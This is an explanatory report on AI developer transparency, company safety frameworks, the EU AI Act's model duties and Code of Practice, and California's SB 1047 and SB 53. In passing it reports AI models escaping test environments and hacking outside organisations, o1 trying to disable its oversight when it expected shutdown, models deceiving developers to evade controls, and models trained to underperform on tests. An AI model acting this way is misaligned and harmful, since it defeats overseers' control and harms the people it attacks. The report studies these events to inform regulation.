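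They found that developers collect some of this information but generally don't publish it, even as totals. For example, companies that host their models watch for abuse but rarely publish summaries of what they find. Users can send complaints but seldom learn the outcome. Anthropic was a partial exception because it had published analyses of how people use Claude. Academics, journalists and civil society groups supplied much of the other evidence, such as research on jobs and energy use.

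Pratt and Tanjaya give five reasons for this:

- Nobody has agreed on what to report or who should do it.
- The company that builds an app has the data, but privacy rules or competition may stop it from passing the data to the model's developer.
- Publishing evidence of harm can attract lawsuits and bad publicity.
- There is little shared infrastructure for collecting reports.
- Developers of open models cannot see what happens on other people's computers.

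These difficulties are real, but some don't apply to a company that runs its own chatbot. It already has the usage data and could publish totals without identifying anyone. For such a company, the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity is probably the more important reason not to publish. Pratt and Tanjaya therefore recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting where companies' interests conflict with the public's.

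### Late and missing system cards

Publishing a report on each major model was one of the easier White House commitments to keep, and one of the few that outsiders can check by looking at dates. In 2025, several developers published these reports late or not at all.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company explained that it had considered the first version experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had written detailed ones for earlier Llama models.

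Google's explanation is unconvincing, because people were already using the model, and a card published three weeks later could not help them decide whether to start. OpenAI had a better argument, at least on the wording. As one of the first seven signatories, it had promised reports only on models more powerful than the industry's current best. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 accepted a version that covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, even if the company trails its rivals. But GPT-4.1 was a product for programmers to build software on, and they needed to know its weaknesses whether or not it was the most powerful model available.

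Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies in their index (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish a report by the day of release.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At least twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, so those three frameworks were not a result of the commitments. xAI released only a draft by the February 2025 deadline. It promised a final version within three months but published it after six.

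Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had not published a framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

Most frameworks set if-then rules for a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with filters for dangerous questions about such weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights.

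For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | First framework | Later changes | A weakness the index identified | Grade for framework |
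|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Weakened its promise to pause in version 3.0 | Thresholds in words rather than numbers | B− |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Since April 2025, may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Leaders can overrule the internal safety group | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Added manipulation, models with harmful goals, and internal use | Unclear who could stop a release without executives' consent | C |
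| Meta | February 2025 | Added detail on how it identifies risks | No system for auditing the framework | C− |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Published a fuller version in August 2025 | No procedure linking thresholds to release decisions | D |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− for their frameworks although neither had published one, largely because the rating took account of Chinese regulation. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. A company can reasonably oppose that statement and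 still test its models carefully.

The frameworks have become longer and more detailed, possibly as much because of approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States as because of the Seoul promise. But the promise to stop if a model's risks stay too high has weakened. The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors were doing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the change as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

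Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A company that stops alone loses customers and influence, and a less careful rival may carry on. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. The argument about rivals is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Withholding a model that could help people make weapons achieves less if another company's model already does so, but the existence of a similar model elsewhere doesn't make a model that might escape its developer's control any safer.

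### What outsiders could not check

All these studies are limited by what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often could not distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. It had to assume that official statements were true, and it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely publish the figure. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a framework whether anyone inside the company argued for delaying a release, or whether staff ran the tests before or after the decision. Even an accurate report does not establish how reliable the tests were.

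On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. It said this in an amended S-1 filing, the document that an American company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public. Under the policy, the company meets the threshold if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

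Nobody outside the company could have worked this out from a model card, because the judgement depended on internal data and a forecast. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to some of that data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

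Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access that most developers do not give, and METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's estimate but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

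## European Union duties for general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking the promises they made to the White House and in Seoul. The European Union's AI Act has made several of the same practices legal duties since 2 August 2025. Most of the Act covers AI systems according to their use, such as hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models themselves, whatever anyone builds on them.

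The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, many legislators concluded that regulating uses was not enough, because companies that build on a model cannot repair its faults. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that codes of conduct would be enough for models. That December, negotiators compromised on fairly light duties for all model providers and heavier ones for providers of the most powerful models.

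### What every provider must do

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 53 of the Act gives the providers of such models four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
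- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

The copyright duty depends on an earlier EU law, which lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not objected. A newspaper can object by putting a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider's policy must ensure that its web crawlers find and obey such notices.

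The Commission issued a template for the public summary in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources in general terms, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer. A large publisher can therefore find out that a provider scraped its website, but not which articles it took. Owners of small websites may not be able to find out whether a provider scraped their site.

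A company that adapts another firm's model doesn't normally become a provider. Under the guidelines, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

### Systemic risk and the exemption for open models

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it based on factors such as the model's test results and number of business users.

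Article 55 requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Open models get a partial exemption, which ends if they pose systemic risk.

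| Duty | Ordinary model | Open model that qualifies | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

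To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not qualify, because its training compute is above the threshold and because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

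The exemption for open models makes sense for documentation, because anyone can examine these models directly. It also makes sense to keep the safety duties for powerful open models, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. However, providers will find it harder to reduce the risks of a model whose safeguards users can remove.

### Dates and penalties

No one could enforce the duties for their first year, until the Commission gained powers to investigate and fine providers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is still in its grace period.

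The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 30% of turnover, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

### How the Code of Practice took shape

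Article 55 does not specify which risks to test for or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in such details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, was one of the experts.

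The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They missed their May deadline and finished on 10 July. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final version, partly because the experts merged some.

The treatment of discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights changed the most. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third required providers to assess only four kinds of risk and made it optional to consider threats to fundamental rights. Civil society groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. The final version requires providers to look for such threats but lets them decide whether any they find are systemic risks.

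Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters. The companies did have more access than most participants. They also knew things the drafters needed to know, such as how long an evaluation takes, so a weaker text after a meeting is not in itself evidence of improper influence.

### The chapters on transparency and copyright

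According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, two of the Code's three chapters are for all providers, and the third, on safety and security, is only for the few with the most advanced models.

The transparency chapter is mainly a form on which providers give details of the model, including its size, design, licence, training data, training compute and energy use. The form shows who may see each item. Companies that build on the model get some of the information, and providers usually have 14 days to answer requests for more. Only the authorities receive the training compute figure, so the form does not make it public.

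Under the copyright chapter, a provider promises to:

1. write a copyright policy and follow it;
2. not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and avoid websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates;
3. obey machine-readable objections, including robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may not visit;
4. reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works;
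5. give rights holders a contact person and handle their complaints.

Providers don't have to publish the policy, though the drafters encouraged them to release a summary. Organisations of authors, performers and publishers said the final rules failed to protect their members. Their complaint about evidence is reasonable, because a writer who suspects a company ignored an objection has little means of proving it.

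### One model under the safety and security chapter

Suppose a provider expects to use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a closed model that is likely to be very good at programming. The provider notifies the Commission and within four weeks draws up a safety framework. The framework describes when the provider will run quick tests during development and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

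The provider then identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must also search for other risks. For each systemic risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shut down its computers.

The provider then tests the model. Because a gang may get past the safeguards, the testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and enough time and computing power to bring out its full abilities. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the provider has already shown to be safe, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider combines the results with other evidence, such as reports of past attacks, to estimate how likely the harm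 is and how severe it would be.

The provider decides whether a model's risk is acceptable using tiers it defined in advance. For cyberattacks, the lower tier might be a model that can exploit known flaws in a small company's network, and the upper tier a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. If a new model scores just below the upper tier, the provider cannot simply release it. It must leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and users may find better ways to prompt the model. It could limit access to approved security firms, block dangerous requests and then repeat the analysis. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model.

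The provider sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. It contains the test results, the safeguards, any outside evaluators' reports, the reasons for releasing the model and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

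After release, the provider monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the provider learns that the model was involved.

| Incident | Time limit for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
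| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

As in Seoul, each company decides how much risk to accept. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, but it sees the company's full reasoning, including details kept from the public, and can now demand changes if that reasoning is poor.

### Who signed, and why others refused

On 1 August 2025, the Commission named 26 signatories to its AI Code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

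The European Commission gave providers a reason to sign the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice. It said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the Code. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

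Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But the Code's text, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, says that it helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". Meta has a point about the detail, since Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention the Code's outside evaluators or its two-day limit for reporting incidents. However, the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, and a company that declines the Code can propose other methods that achieve the same result.

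xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. It therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Google signed everything but warned that the rules could slow down approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law.

Mistral signed the Code too, although its chief executive had joined the heads of more than 40 European companies that July in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

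### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with talks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the first year. It planned to continue them and to use its formal powers when the dialogues were not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after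 release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A year after the duty to publish training summaries began, many providers had published only sketchy ones or none.

By then, two incidents had made questions about safety more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

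On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Regnier also said the Act was "fully enforced", which was true for models but not for high-risk systems, whose rules do not yet apply.

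In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

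Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore not publicly fined a model provider or restricted a model.

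Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can also see the evidence. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach, it can act before opening proceedings, for example by temporarily keeping a model off the market.

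The same regulation lets the Commission's evaluators demand the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging, so that it cannot see which tests they run. These rights could remove a weakness of earlier external testing, in which the company decided what the testers saw. The Commission still needs people who can use that access. In autumn 2026 the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Swiss organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

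### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence under the AI Act, which generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, a model can hack a company in Europe during a test without its developer breaking the Act, though other laws may still apply.

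The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as its use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code also covers a model's whole life, including training. This argument is stronger if the company had already released the model or a close version of it, because the duties clearly applied by then, than if it had never released the model and might never do so.

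The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to trials a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these models were supposed to stay inside it. Legal experts disputed the Act's reach in October, and only the EU's courts could settle the matter. It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment, since a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research may never place it on the market.

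### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for models, the compute threshold and the exemption for open models.

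The Commission can no longer turn a code of practice into generally binding rules by approving it in an implementing act. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The lawmakers explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a provider complies. Signing a code therefore makes compliance easier to show, but is not a defence in itself.

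The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. For a chatbot in this category, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates. The Act's chapter on models contains no such right of inspection. The omnibus also requires that the Office have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so this guarantees no money.

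### Burden, vagueness and unchecked claims

The objection about cost is strongest for small companies, which need lawyers and engineers to write the same documents as Google. The Article 55 duties mostly do not apply to them, because those duties generally start at 10^25 operations of training compute. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, needs about 7 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can pay this can also pay for safety tests, though the tests may delay its product. The documentation duties start at a hundredth of that compute and apply to many more firms.

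Critics also call the rules vague. Terms such as "acceptable" risk and "state-of-the-art" evaluation leave a provider unsure whether it has done enough, and let a careless one claim that it has. The drafters had reason to avoid a fixed list of tests, which would soon be out of date and which companies could train their models to pass. The Code is precise where it can be, as in its deadlines for reporting incidents. But companies will learn what counts as "acceptable" risk only after the Commission has rejected a provider's reasons for accepting one.

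The AI Office relies largely on what providers tell it. In November 2026, three organisations, including Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Office can already run its own tests, and since August employees and business customers have been able to report suspected violations confidentially. Whistleblowers may be the easier source of evidence because they know which questions to ask.

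### Training compute as a measure of risk

The most technical dispute is over the 10^25 threshold for training compute. Compute is related to what a model can do, but the law is meant to prevent harm, and a large model trained to write fluently in 50 languages may be less dangerous than a smaller one trained on virus genetics. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support fixed thresholds.

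A fixed threshold also gets less accurate over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^25 model with an eighth of the compute:

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24

The new model would be as capable as the old one but well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies train models above 10^25 FLOP that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold then misses some capable models and includes some unremarkable ones. Distillation and longer working time add to the problem because the threshold does not fully count them.

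Defenders of the compute threshold, such as the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, see compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A provider can estimate compute before training, but it can measure dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, which a company can lower by training the model to do badly. The EU does not rely on compute alone, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models.

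This is a good defence of having a threshold, but it depends on the Commission using those other powers. If it never designates a dangerous model below 10^25, the threshold alone will decide which models are covered. Raising the threshold would spare more ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones trained efficiently, and lowering it would do the reverse. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. That would also cover a large developer's small and unreleased models, but it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

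## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three require much less of developers than SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

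### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), developers would have had to test these models for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and hire outside auditors every year. They would also have had to write a safety plan before training and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

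The most contested part of SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued, and a court would have decided how much risk was too much, a decision the Seoul commitments left to each company.

Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. So did eight of California's members of Congress, which was unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The legislature passed it anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model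 was being used in a risky setting.

Critics also objected that a compute threshold goes out of date, and that the bill did not allow for other measures as the technology changed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The cost test could also stop covering a model if computing power became cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier for the EU threshold, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If computing power became a third cheaper, the same training run would cost about $93 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

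Newsom's objection about small models applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same 10^26 threshold. His two decisions are easier to reconcile given what each law would do to a company it covered by mistake. Publishing a document about a harmless model takes little work, but having to prove in court that the model was safe to release could be very expensive.

### The case for "trust but verify"

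After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but makes sure that other people can check what they say.

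The report argued that governments could act before harm occurred, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It suggested using forecasts, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence.

Their first historical case was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student who meant only to count the machines on the network released a self-copying program that compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network, because by then too much depended on the original design.

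The other two main cases concerned concealment. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was dangerous, but the companies publicly stressed doubt about the danger. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company described such forecasts as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks, and that independent experts should check these disclosures.

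They also described three successes: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. The requirement did not make cars less useful or American carmakers less competitive.

This history is good evidence that a company may hide what it knows when the truth would hurt sales. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, as the paper acknowledged, since several have published worrying results about their own models. For instance, OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of tests in which it was led to expect a shutdown. None of the six cases involves early rules that held back a useful technology for little benefit, so they don't show how often that happens.

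### The report's advice, and what became of it

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose more about where they get their data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights, how they test before release, and how people use their models. They generally preferred publication to confidential reports, because journalists, researchers and ordinary users are often the first to notice harm. They also noted that American courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than of subjective judgements. A duty to publish a test score is therefore probably easier to defend in court than a duty to say how dangerous a model is.

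The report described outside testers as valuable because they are numerous, varied and independent of developers. But companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw can lose access to the model. The report therefore supported a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

It suggested that lawmakers consider whistleblower protections for contractors as well as employees. It also pointed out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal, so a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking could fail to protect someone who reports such a release.

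The paper proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended starting with a short list of well-defined harms, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones, and revising the list as reports came in. It also recommended criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, which is hard to combine with a short list.

They advised basing thresholds on a measure that suits the purpose and that officials can easily update. A threshold based on staff numbers or revenue protects small companies, one based on test results identifies models with dangerous abilities, and one based on user numbers identifies models that many people depend on.

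SB 53 followed much of this advice, usually in a reduced form.

| Subject | What SB 53 adopted | What it changed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public information on risk management, security and testing | Nothing on how people use models, or on data, which a 2024 California law covers |
| Outside assessment | Disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | No duty to use them, and no safe harbor |
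| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel in large companies | Covers only employees who work on serious risks, and no contractors |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, and a way for the public to report | A very short list of incidents, which only the legislature can extend |
| Thresholds | A compute test combined with a revenue test | State officials can recommend changes but cannot make them |

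Lobbying explains some of the omissions. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the technology industry persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's safety and liability provisions. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030. Late amendments narrowed the group of protected whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A salesperson who learns that a colleague faked a safety test might therefore get no protection from SB 53, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

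### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

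The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons. The framework must cover risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models. But the law sets no standard for how good any of these measures must be. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers must say "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. Developers set their own rules in the framework and are then legally required to follow them.

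A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

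**Summaries of internal use.** California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office does not publish these summaries. This requirement is one of the ways SB 53 goes beyond the voluntary White House commitments, which did not require companies to report on models they kept to themselves. It is hard to decide how much a summary should contain.

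**Incident reports.** A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025). The law counts only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals the weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
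- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Theft of the weights is therefore not reportable on its own. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must report the theft within five days even if nobody is hurt.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing or false documents, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own frameworks. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company 3%. A Californian fine is therefore unlikely to deter a large company by itself. Bad publicity, or evidence that injured people could use in a lawsuit, may be a stronger deterrent.

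Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model in March, lets its engineers use it, and starts selling access in September. Through the spring and summer, the developer sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It publishes the transparency report in September. If the model breaks into another company's computers in June and steals data without injuring anyone, the developer probably doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

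A smaller company with an equally powerful model only has to publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. These lighter requirements protect start-ups, but low revenue does not make a developer's model less dangerous.

### New York and Illinois

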